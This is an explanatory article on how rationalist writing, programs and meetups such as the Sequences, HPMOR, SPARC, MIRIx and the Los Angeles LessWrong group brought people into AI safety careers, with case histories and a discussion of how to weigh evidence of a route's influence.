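# Recruitment from rationalist writing and programs into AI safety careers

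## What is the rationalist route into AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People now enter the field through university groups, fellowships and jobs at AI companies. Few of those openings existed in the late 2000s, and many of the people who took up the subject then first read about it in blog posts about human reasoning. In the early 2010s, a Harry Potter fan fiction and a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers also began to bring people into the field.

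The rationalist route is any path into AI safety that starts with rationalist writing, a rationalist meetup or a program run by a rationalist organization. These starting points all belong to the rationalist community, a loose set of people and groups interested in better reasoning and, from early on, in risk from AI. The machine-learning route goes through machine-learning study, research mentorship or work at an AI laboratory, though many careers include parts of both routes.

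### The communities and organizations

The rationalist community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superhuman AI since the late 1990s. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. Yudkowsky's posts there became the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, they supplied the first content of LessWrong, a forum where readers could also post, in February 2009. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the theme as how to form more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. AI was one subject among several, so readers who came for the advice on thinking could also encounter the argument about AI. Activity on the site fell in 2015 and 2016, and a new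 team took over in 2017. LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, has carried technical posts since 2018.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than the rationalist community. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, one that would be good for people. It took its present name in January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and a few months later cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI was for a long time the main home of agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoning agent is, largely without reference to current AI systems.

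The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. According to Andrew Critch's *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, he, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith set it up in Berkeley between 2011 and 2012, and drew on the psychology of cognitive bias for its material. CFAR taught decision-making in general, but Open Philanthropy reported in 2016, in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, that CFAR particularly wanted to increase the supply of people able to work on AI risk. CFAR and MIRI ran several recruiting programs together.

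Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It overlaps with the rationalist community, but an effective altruist may work on malaria or factory farming without ever reading LessWrong, and a LessWrong reader may have no particular interest in charity. EA has also shaped AI safety funding. The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (The Next Web, 2026), which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched in 2011. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* credits the organization's early sympathy for EA with putting it years ahead on AI safety.

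The overlap makes it hard to assign people to one community or the other. Open Philanthropy funded CFAR workshops in 2016 mainly because they introduced people to effective altruism (EA) or strengthened their ties to it. Under the definition above, someone who attended a workshop, joined an EA group and then took a job in AI safety came by the rationalist route, though they might well say they came through EA.

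### Why recruitment began among readers

Before about 2015, a student who wanted to work on AI safety had almost nowhere to apply. Universities offered almost no posts or courses in it, and few funders gave grants for it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a rare exception. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009. When the charity evaluator GiveWell began to look into global catastrophic risks, it had the impression that philanthropists were paying little attention to AI risk. GiveWell recalled in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that it first tried to work out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

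AI safety had no departments or job advertisements to bring in newcomers, but its arguments were already online for anyone to read. Yudkowsky had also thought about using writing to hire. In an April 2003 update to a mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligent AI, he wrote that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. Timelines presumes that this plan turned into the Sequences. By 2009 the institute was calling LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reporting that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the institute there. This is good evidence that the institute saw the forum as a place to find people, but weak evidence of how well the forum worked, because the institute was listing its own accomplishments for the year.

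Few people were involved. When MIRI (2014) announced its seventh research workshop, planned for May of that year, every listed participant had attended an earlier one.

Other routes into the field opened soon afterwards. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together for a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that June, later called it the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute also recommended a round of project grants in 2015. By the spring of 2016, MIRI was inviting applications for two summer events. One was a fellows program with CFAR for people new to MIRI's research agenda. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program*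 (2016) describes the other as a three-week colloquium with the Oxford institute for researchers from academia and industry. 2015 is therefore a rough boundary, and reading remained a common way into the field long after it.

### Four steps into the field

The rationalist route into AI safety has four distinct steps. The first is exposure, when a person first encounters the idea of risk from advanced AI, or the community concerned with it, through a text or event. The second is becoming convinced that the risk is real and deserves some of one's own working life. The third is learning to do the work, which might mean learning mathematics, machine-learning engineering or policy analysis, as well as which problems are open. The fourth is getting a paid position through a grant, fellowship or job.

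People don't always take these steps in order. Some become convinced only after they have started learning, and years can pass between steps. Some routes also cover fewer steps than others, such as a novel that can introduce someone to AI safety but not lead directly to a job. MIRI could cover several steps because it both hosted events and employed people. On the page for MIRIx, a program of local workshops, MIRI wrote that it funded the program to expose more people to AI safety problems, find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and find people to hire.

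Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came to AI safety by several routes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, includes his account. At 14 Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a European summer program with roots in CFAR. At Cambridge he spent time with the university's EA group, but he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization from the EA movement, persuaded him to stop waiting for certainty and gather information. After graduating he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on back-to-back AI safety internships at the Future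 of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, after which Anthropic offered him a job.

Nanda's first exposure was through rationalist fiction. His conviction grew over years, helped by a rationalist camp, an EA group and the internships. He learned much of the work inside research organizations, and an AI company hired him. Researchers counting first exposures would attribute his career to HPMOR, but they would attribute it to the internships if they counted what came just before the job.

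### The main routes by date

The texts came first, between 2006 and 2010. MIRI had summer interns from 2008 and visiting fellows from 2009, but most of the in-person programs date from 2012 to 2018. Several of these were free for participants.

| Route | Dates | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | November 2006 to April 2009 | Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI |
| LessWrong | From February 2009 | Forum that started from those essays |
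| HPMOR | 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015 | Yudkowsky's serial Harry Potter fan fiction |
| SPARC | From 2012 | Summer camp for mathematically gifted high-school students |
| MIRI workshops | From November 2012 | Research meetings on MIRI's mathematical problems, at first about a week long |
| MIRIx | Mid-2014 to 2024 at the latest | Local workshops that volunteers ran and MIRI paid for |
| MIRI summer fellowship | From July 2015 | Two- to three-week program by MIRI and CFAR for would-be researchers |
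| ESPR | From 2016 | European program on the model of SPARC |
| AIRCS | February 2018 to early 2020 | Four-day workshops on AI risk for programmers and computer scientists |
| MATS | From 2021 | Research mentorship program in AI safety, originally at Stanford |

The EA Forum dates the founding of LessWrong to early March 2009, a few weeks later than the site's own history does. Sources also differ by about a year on when SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, began. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) gave the program's age as three years, which points to 2013. Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, written while he was helping to plan the second camp, is better evidence, and it calls the 2012 camp the first. SPARC still exists, and Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*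 seeks funding for a free ten-day program with roughly 30 students.

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began as EuroSPARC, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to CFAR included money for an eight-day pilot that summer with about 20 students. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, which covers a later grant, describes the program as a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19.

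MIRI announced its MIRIx program in mid-2014 and had ended it by 2024. Its summer fellowship first ran from 7 to 26 July 2015, and *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited people to apply to the fifth annual program in August 2019. AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) held its most recent workshops shortly before the pandemic, and MIRI wrote in *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* that as of 2023 it was not actively planning more.

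### What would show that a route mattered

Writers on the subject easily confuse three kinds of evidence about whether a route mattered. First exposure is the text or event a person encountered first. Self-reported influence is the person's own judgment of what influenced them. Counterfactual effect is what a program changed, compared with what would have happened without it.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school but did not expect human-level AI any time soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Kidd ranked his university EA group first, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second, and HPMOR fourth of seven. By his own account HPMOR was a real influence, but other things did more to turn him towards a career in AI safety.

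Self-reports are limited because the answers depend on the question and on who asks it. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* used several measures of influence, and CFAR and LessWrong looked as important as the leading organizations and authors on some but less important on others. Rose rightly reported how respondents first heard of the ideas separately from what had helped them. Bergal warns that respondents to a similar survey in 2023 may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking the questions.

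Counterfactual effect is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can observe what participants would have done without the program. Participants can only guess, and their guesses vary widely. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to his path, but that he would probably have entered the field anyway, which suggests they got him there sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that being persuaded to take AI safety seriously might have taken about six months longer without people at Oxford who already did. Marius Hobbhahn made a much larger claim for MATS, saying that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he founded, would not exist without it.

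Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions for its 2016 grant to CFAR included whether CFAR had documented changes of plan attributable to its programs, and how likely scholarship holders would have been to attend without the money. A firmer test of a program's effect would compare how many of the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected ended up in AI safety. Interviews with people who entered the field cannot provide that comparison. Rose acknowledges this limitation in the 2020 survey, which captured very little about people who started towards this kind of work and then changed direction.

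The date of first exposure matters too. In 2010, people who missed LessWrong had few other chances to come across AI safety, so finding the forum could plausibly have determined whether someone entered the field. A student who misses it now may well hear about AI safety from a university group, a video or the news. Bergal's impression is that before 2023 many more people came in through effective altruism, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. If so, LessWrong probably deserves more credit for a researcher who first encountered AI safety there in 2010 than for one who did so in 2025.

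## How did fiction and blogs bring readers into alignment research?

Most of the texts that brought people into AI safety were stories and essays mainly about other subjects. Readers typically picked one up for pleasure, or for advice on thinking more clearly, and liked it enough to look for more. That search led them to the Sequences, in which Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. Readers who were convinced could then find people to talk to and unsolved problems to work on at LessWrong.

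Many readers became involved without being recruited by another person. When respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey described how they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas such as rationality, another person had played a part in only 36% of cases. Rose, who sorted the answers, credited HPMOR rather than the friend when a friend had merely mentioned the story and the respondent had then read it all and moved on to LessWrong. Rose reasoned that any friend could have recommended HPMOR, but that no other book could have replaced it.

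### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky's plan to attract programmers with a book on rationality did not work as he intended. Early readers found the drafts unexciting and much preferred *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a story he was writing in his time off from the book. It eventually ran to 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In the story, Harry's aunt and her husband, an Oxford professor, have brought him up on science, and he arrives at Hogwarts wanting to run experiments on magic.

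*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* gives readers practice in a way of thinking, though AI plays no part in the plot. On the train to school, Harry sets Hermione a puzzle from experimental psychology. He tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and she may test other triplets before she names it. Like most people, she tries triplets that fit her first guess, hears "yes" each time and settles on a rule that is too narrow. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. She could have found it by testing a triplet she expected to fail. Yudkowsky had used the same puzzle in a 2007 essay in the Sequences, so a reader who enjoyed the scene could find a fuller explanation there.

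The most detailed account of what readers learn from HPMOR comes from a grant recommendation by Oliver Habryka (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Habryka led the team running LessWrong and was also a manager of the fund, which makes grants with money from many individual donors in the EA movement. He thought HPMOR taught scientific thinking in three ways. Readers follow a character's thoughts as he forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. They learn real findings, such as those on cognitive biases, because the characters need them to decide what to do. They can also solve the story's mysteries before the ending, and many did. Habryka added that some characters care about humanity's long-term future and take large personal steps to protect it.

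Mikhail Samin, who organized the Russian print edition of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, argues in *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum* (2025) that the book gives readers some intuitions relevant to AI, but that it mainly moves mathematically minded teenagers to act on trying to save the world. That effect may matter most for recruitment. If Samin is right, the book prepared readers for the argument about AI, even though it doesn't make that argument itself.

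Yudkowsky posted HPMOR under the pen name Less Wrong and told readers about MIRI and CFAR in notes alongside the chapters. *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101*, from the end of 2013, is largely a fundraising appeal. It says that a new donor's $2,500 could become $20,000 for MIRI once matching gifts were added, and that other donors would match up to $150,000 for CFAR. It also links to summaries of MIRI's year and mentions the excitement of its recent workshops. Readers who came for the next chapter thus learned that an organization was working on AI risk and held research meetings.

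Nobody has a firm count of HPMOR's readers. Habryka estimated hundreds of thousands or more, and noted that the story was the most reviewed Harry Potter story on FanFiction.net, where it first appeared. Neither the estimate nor the ranking measures how many people finished the story or how many followed the links.

### The Sequences

The Sequences are harder to read than HPMOR, but they contain Yudkowsky's argument about AI, which HPMOR lacks. LessWrong's summary of them, *Rationality*, distinguishes epistemic rationality, or systematic methods of finding out the truth, from instrumental rationality, or systematic methods of making the world more as we would like it to be. The argument about AI draws on both, since a reader has to reason about a mind unlike any human one and say what people would want from it.

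The case starts from the claim that something can be intelligent without sharing human values. Evolution produced eyes and wings without any concern for the animals that suffered along the way, so a process can be effective without being kind. Yudkowsky then argues that people leave out most of what they want when they state a wish. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem, because the user can never list everything that matters.

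In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that giving an AI even a nearly complete list of human values could be disastrous. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one pleasant experience, repeated forever. A powerful AI would therefore be dangerous unless its makers got a great deal right.

This argument has an unusual advantage for recruiting readers because it ends in the technical problem of how to give a machine the right goals. A reader who accepts it has a question to work on, which is more inviting to a mathematically inclined reader than a general warning. AI also comes up late enough to seem like one more case of a familiar difficulty. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of part of the collected essays, presents the problem of specifying one's own values as one that comes up in building institutions,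 choosing a charity and designing safe AI.

The difficulty of the essays probably put off some readers and impressed others. In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected to advising technical readers to skip the essays on quantum mechanics. Mihaly Barasz, a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had found the site through HPMOR but became seriously interested in working for MIRI only after reading those essays. Another commenter replied that this was selection bias, because nobody knew how many medallists the same essays had driven away from MIRI. That is a fair objection, but Barasz's case shows that the fiction and the essays could influence the same person in different ways.

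### Slate Star Codex and Wait But Why

Slate Star Codex drew readers in more slowly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written on LessWrong as Yvain, started the blog in 2013 and has continued it since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. He writes about medicine, psychology, politics and many other subjects, and regularly returns to AI. A reader could follow the blog for years for its posts on antidepressants and get used to the idea that intelligent people took AI risk seriously. Alexander also wrote a question-and-answer introduction to superintelligence that was much shorter than the Sequences and required less background knowledge.

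In the 2020 survey, Slate Star Codex was a less common first exposure than school and university classes, which surprised Rose. But many of the blog's readers had presumably come from LessWrong and already knew the argument, so the blog may have kept people interested more often than it introduced them to it. A question about first exposure would miss that influence.

Wait But Why, Tim Urban's illustrated blog, developed outside the rationalist community. In early 2015, Urban published a two-part post on superintelligence, based on the work of Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The post was long, but a newcomer could finish it in an evening. Urban goes straight to AI without first trying to change how the reader thinks. The blog has no technical forum, so convinced readers had to look elsewhere for something to do. A later post about choosing a career links to 80,000 Hours. Open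 Philanthropy found that some respondents had come in through the AI post and others through the careers post. Together, these two groups were about half the size of the group that credited Giving What We Can, an EA organization that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Rose thought this was surprisingly effective for a general-interest blog.

### The years between reading and working

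Ryan Kidd read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but he started out in climate activism. During a physics PhD at the University of Queensland, he helped run the EA group and then modelled nuclear winter. He turned to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*. According to the account Asya Bergal collected, he then took an introductory AI safety course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organizations and joined the pilot of MATS. During the pilot, he sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve the program, and the team invited him to join. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

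Other readers describe similar gaps between reading HPMOR and getting into AI safety. Nanda was still heading for finance years after he read it. An IMO medallist who replied to Samin's post in 2025 had read it ten years earlier and said it was only part of the reason they got into AI safety.

Some people concluded that advanced AI would be important or frightening without reading any of these texts, and that did not lead them into the field either. One of Bergal's interviewees decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that making it go well was important, but he did not know anyone was working on the problem. Another knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. Both entered the field after meeting people at university or on a retreat. Bergal's accounts are mostly lightly edited summaries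 written by the AI model Claude, so they are better evidence for the order of events than for anyone's exact reasons.

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the median respondent was 20 at first exposure, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year of first exposure was 2015. Because Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers for people who had come to their attention from 2017 onwards, Rose estimated that respondents took roughly two to four years on average to go from first exposure to being noticed. This estimate leaves out readers who went into other work.

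Texts are therefore better at introducing people to alignment research than at recruiting them into it. Bergal suspects that programs and events, especially in-person ones, often lead people who had engaged with the subject online in an "abstract or detached way" to see a career change as a real possibility. Her job is to fund such programs, so she has a reason to favour them, but Kidd's and Nanda's histories fit what she describes.

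### Free copies for olympiad winners

Supporters thought that giving the novel HPMOR to talented teenagers could lead some of them into alignment research. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give printed copies to participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The books would go to about 650 people, at roughly $43 per person.

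Habryka supported the grant mainly because of who would read the book. He expected olympiad contestants to be exceptionally able and young enough for new information to influence their choice of university or career. He had also seen that a substantial number of leading people in the community, including some of the fund's managers and grant recipients, had come in through HPMOR. Mathematics had a further advantage over other competitions because contestants inspired by the book could go on to SPARC or ESPR. The team was the weakest part of the case. Habryka didn't know Yagudin, but was reassured partly because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind the Russian edition. Samin later denied that they had coordinated.

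Commenters criticized the grant on several grounds, including cost. One of them, Morgan, pointed out that books about effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. Morgan also doubted that the winners of a mathematics olympiad needed help with reasoning. Ben Pace replied that mathematical ability and clear thinking about important questions are different skills. As a student at Oxford, he had known many people who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics to a practical problem. Yagudin and Habryka added that the organizers had read HPMOR and were happy to give it as a prize, but would probably not have given out a book promoting effective altruism.

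These replies address the choice of book better than the lack of evidence. Habryka knew of people who had read HPMOR and joined the community, but he had no figures for those who read it and did not join. He could not estimate how many of the 650 would change their plans, or tell whether the most interested would have found the story online anyway.

Other commenters thought the book might do harm. Some readers consider HPMOR badly written, and some look down on fan fiction in general, so a contestant who disliked it might form a poor opinion of the ideas attached to it. This worry had come up before in *Author's Note 119*, a LessWrong discussion of one of Yudkowsky's appeals to readers, where someone who had greatly enjoyed HPMOR feared that it made a range of important beliefs "look ridiculous by association". Habryka told the commenters that HPMOR was already fairly well known among olympiad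 contestants and that the prize would not explicitly mention effective altruism. He thought that at worst a few people would come to dislike HPMOR or CFAR.

It is harder to judge whether using fiction to draw people in is manipulative. James Miller, an economist who knew Yudkowsky and had donated to the institute, praised HPMOR in 2012 as an excellent marketing strategy for ideas about AI that most people would otherwise dismiss. In the 2019 debate, one commenter said nobody should be trying to persuade IMO participants to join the EA community. Habryka agreed, and said it would be wrong to press high-school students to join. He wanted them to think better and to think about the long-term future, and he expected the olympiads' organizers to have good rules for protecting minors.

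That answer is only partly convincing. Habryka had supported the grant in part because earlier readers had joined the community, and he expected a pamphlet for SPARC and ESPR to accompany the book. Not mentioning effective altruism put less pressure on contestants, but it also made it harder for them to see who was interested in their careers and why. On the other hand, the prize was a long novel that they could ignore. A plain note about who had paid for the book and what they hoped for would have answered most of the objection.

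The Long-Term Future Fund did not pay this grant in the end. A private donor stepped in while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still considering it, according to *April 2019* (2019), the fund's official record of the round. It is unclear how many copies reached contestants. The 2020 IMO moved online because of the pandemic, and Samin thought that Yagudin should have returned most of the money.

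### The Russian edition

In 2018 Samin set out to raise about 1.1 million roubles to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation. More than 7,000 people gave 11.4 million roubles, about $175,000 at the time, and he printed 21,000 three-volume copies. About 11,000 went to the people who had paid for them.

Kocherga, a rationalist centre in Moscow, handed out around 5,000 printed copies of the story to 3,000 people who had paid for them. Its organizers wrote in *Kocherga's leaflet* that most of these readers did not know much about LessWrong or effective altruism, so they put a leaflet about both, and about the centre, in with each set.

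In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin said he hoped to give the remaining copies to winners of international and Russian olympiads, who would read the book, share it with friends and take on some of its values. He would then email them about 80,000 Hours and other EA material, in the hope that some would join the community and choose a problem to work on. He was in a hurry because a new Russian law against mentioning LGBTQ people in books might have made HPMOR illegal to distribute. By August 2024 he and his helpers had sent 1,400 copies to olympiad winners, more than 1,000 to public libraries and hundreds to students of computer science and machine learning.

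Samin had delivered the copies, the expensive part of his plan, at about $5 each, but most of the planned emails were never sent. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, from January 2025, he wrote that he had contact details for 1,500 winners, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Neither he nor anyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community had time to write to them, so he was asking strangers to do it. The one exception was an email to some winners who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows.

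Samin also reported that nearly everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. This is an anecdote from the book's most committed promoter, who was unsure whether the pattern held elsewhere, but it could be roughly true of a small group with few other ways to hear about the subject in Russian. The two IMO medallists who replied to him disagreed with each other about his plan. One, who had come to AI safety partly through HPMOR, called it extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience.

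A LessWrong commenter said the plan "screams 'cult tactic'" because it singled out valuable people to help the EA community. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided they should. He had a stronger answer than the supporters of the 2019 grant because every winner had asked for the book. Many had also asked for *The Precipice* or *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI risk, so they knew what subject the sender had in mind.

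### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public that, unlike HPMOR, states its conclusion in the title. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose or check what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superhuman system with the wrong goals would defeat any human attempt to stop it, and everyone would die. They call for an international agreement to halt the development of such systems.

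Yudkowsky's Sequences gave readers a technical problem to solve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers are nowhere near solving it and that governments must act first. The book is therefore more likely to send people into policy or campaigning than into alignment research, which fits MIRI's move from mathematics towards public communication in the years before it was published.

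The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but its effect on careers is much harder to trace than its sales. Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023 came too early to include it. Its readers had also seen almost three years of news about ChatGPT and its successors, so the book probably introduced few of them to the idea of dangerous AI. If readers who went on to AI safety take as long as Rose's respondents did, they would come to a funder's attention between 2027 and 2029.

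## What did local meetups and MIRIx groups contribute?

Readers of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex could also meet in person. Volunteers organize LessWrong meetups, usually in a café, a park or someone's home. They also organize Astral Codex Ten (ACX) meetups for readers of Scott Alexander's blog, and in many cities one group serves both readerships. A few groups also held their own research meetings on alignment, and from 2014 MIRI supported these through its MIRIx program.

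### What happens at a meetup

Twice a year, Alexander publishes a worldwide list of Astral Codex Ten (ACX) meetups so that new readers can find one. The 2022 list covered 205 cities, and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) covers more than 180. In 2022, Alexander told readers that all of them were invited, even those who hated the blog. He also advised hosts not to plan activities for a first meeting, since people would probably just want to talk.

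Most groups that described themselves in 2022 were small. The one in Sofia usually drew six to eight people, who met monthly to discuss a blog post, a story or a book. Vienna had about 30 members. A new group in Hyderabad practised exercises from CFAR's handbook, while the one in Zagreb was mostly social. AI is only one subject among many, and someone could attend such a group for months and hear little about it. The events page *Boston Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten* lists an AI safety salon with the researcher Steve Omohundro alongside board-game testing and a meetup about the ballot. *Cambridge LessWrong* lists a reading of *Hamlet* and an evening of variations on the prisoner's dilemma.

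Even so, a meetup can offer regular company and the chance to question someone who already works on AI risk, neither of which readers can get from a book. Regular company may sustain their interest through the years that often separate reading about the problem from working on it. *Asaf Ifergan's Shortform* advertised a beginners' talk on AI risk that LessWrong Israel hosted with the country's EA group. The speaker was Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical researcher whom MIRI paid as an associate.

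A meetup can also prompt interested people to act. Michaël Trazzi describes one where the attendees knew too little about reinforcement learning to discuss a technical paper, so he started telling a student who had competed in the informatics olympiad about a MIRI summer program. He then asked what each of them would do if they were the last alignment researcher on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. The student picked up a marker and started doing mathematics. It is unclear whether this was a rationalist meetup, and one exciting evening is much less than a career change.

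### The Los Angeles group

The best-documented case of a meetup leading to a research career comes from Los Angeles. Scott Garrabrant, who has a PhD in combinatorics from UCLA, wrote his first LessWrong post in June 2013. He was thinking about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or disproved. That December he described an idea to Abram Demski, whom he took to be "just a smart person" at his local LessWrong meetup. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Demski was almost the only other person attempting the same thing, and Demski's proposal was better.

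Demski, then at the University of Southern California, also had a connection to MIRI that Garrabrant lacked. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* show that he had spent a week at a workshop in July 2013, where his earlier work on the problem was one of the topics. Garrabrant had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

On 26 April 2014, Garrabrant, Demski and a few others from the meetup held a one-day workshop, modelled on MIRI's, at a University of Southern California institute in Playa Vista. They opened it to anyone, and MIRI paid for the food. Newcomers needed no experience of AI, but they probably needed enough mathematics to follow MIRI's papers, and the organizers suggested looking at one or two beforehand. One person who was interested but felt under-qualified said they would come anyway.

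The organizers had at first called the event something like a "mini-MIRI workshop". MIRI asked them to stop, because the name implied that MIRI was running it, and suggested "MIRIx" instead, modeled on TEDx, the independently organized events that TED licenses. The group was using the new name by its next meeting, on 14 June. The announcement, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, proposed two questions for the day, on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements and to statements about its own probabilities.

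In August, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Yudkowsky, Soares and others. They had already given up on Garrabrant's original proposal. Soon afterwards, he gave the Los Angeles group a new problem he called the Benford test.

The test takes its name from Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The digit 1 comes first about 30% of the time (log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30103). The test applies this law to a sequence whose numbers soon become too large to calculate. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. This third number either begins with a 1 or doesn't, but people will probably never find out which. A reasoner without time to calculate should therefore assign a probability of about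 30% to its beginning with a 1.

A program passes if it runs within a set time limit and the probabilities it gives to such statements approach log₁₀(2) further along the sequence. A programmer could write in the answer, so the difficulty is to find a general method that arrives at it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) solved this with an algorithm that looks for families of statements whose truth or falsity resembles the tosses of a weighted coin. The algorithm checks the members of a family that it has time to settle, and uses the proportion that are true as its probability for each of the rest.

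For about six months, the group found nothing that passed. *The Bayes Score Meliorizer* records an unsuccessful idea from one day's meeting. In March 2015 Garrabrant found a method, which he thought "really hacky and ugly". He asked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for a summer job to turn it into a paper, and became a MIRI contractor instead. He went to his first MIRI workshop that May and to the summer fellowship in July, and joined the research team full time in December.

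His best-known result came two months later and grew directly out of the Los Angeles problem. Garrabrant realized that he could treat a program's probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices are good if no gambler who starts with limited money can make unlimited winnings by betting against them. Prices that meet this standard pass the Benford test and, in the long run, settle into probabilities that are consistent with one another. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor showed the same day that such prices were possible for a suitable class of gamblers. The resulting paper, *Logical Induction*, appeared in September 2016. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction for mathematicians, has five authors, and only Garrabrant came from the Los Angeles group.

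Some others from the group went on to work with MIRI. Demski became a paid research associate in 2015, and MIRI's attendance lists give MIRI as his affiliation by November 2017. Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd, who were at UCLA and co-wrote the Benford paper, each attended a MIRI workshop in 2015. Alex Mennen, later the group's contact person, attended a 2018 workshop for research interns as one of MIRI's participants. Nobody has published a full attendance list for the Los Angeles meetings, so the share of attendees who went into AI safety is unknown.

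It is harder to say how much credit the meetup deserves. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) traces Garrabrant's job offer directly to that summer's workshops and fellowship. But he had been a MIRI contractor since March, and had worked with Demski for more than a year before attending any of those events. Counting only what came just before each hire would leave out the meetup.

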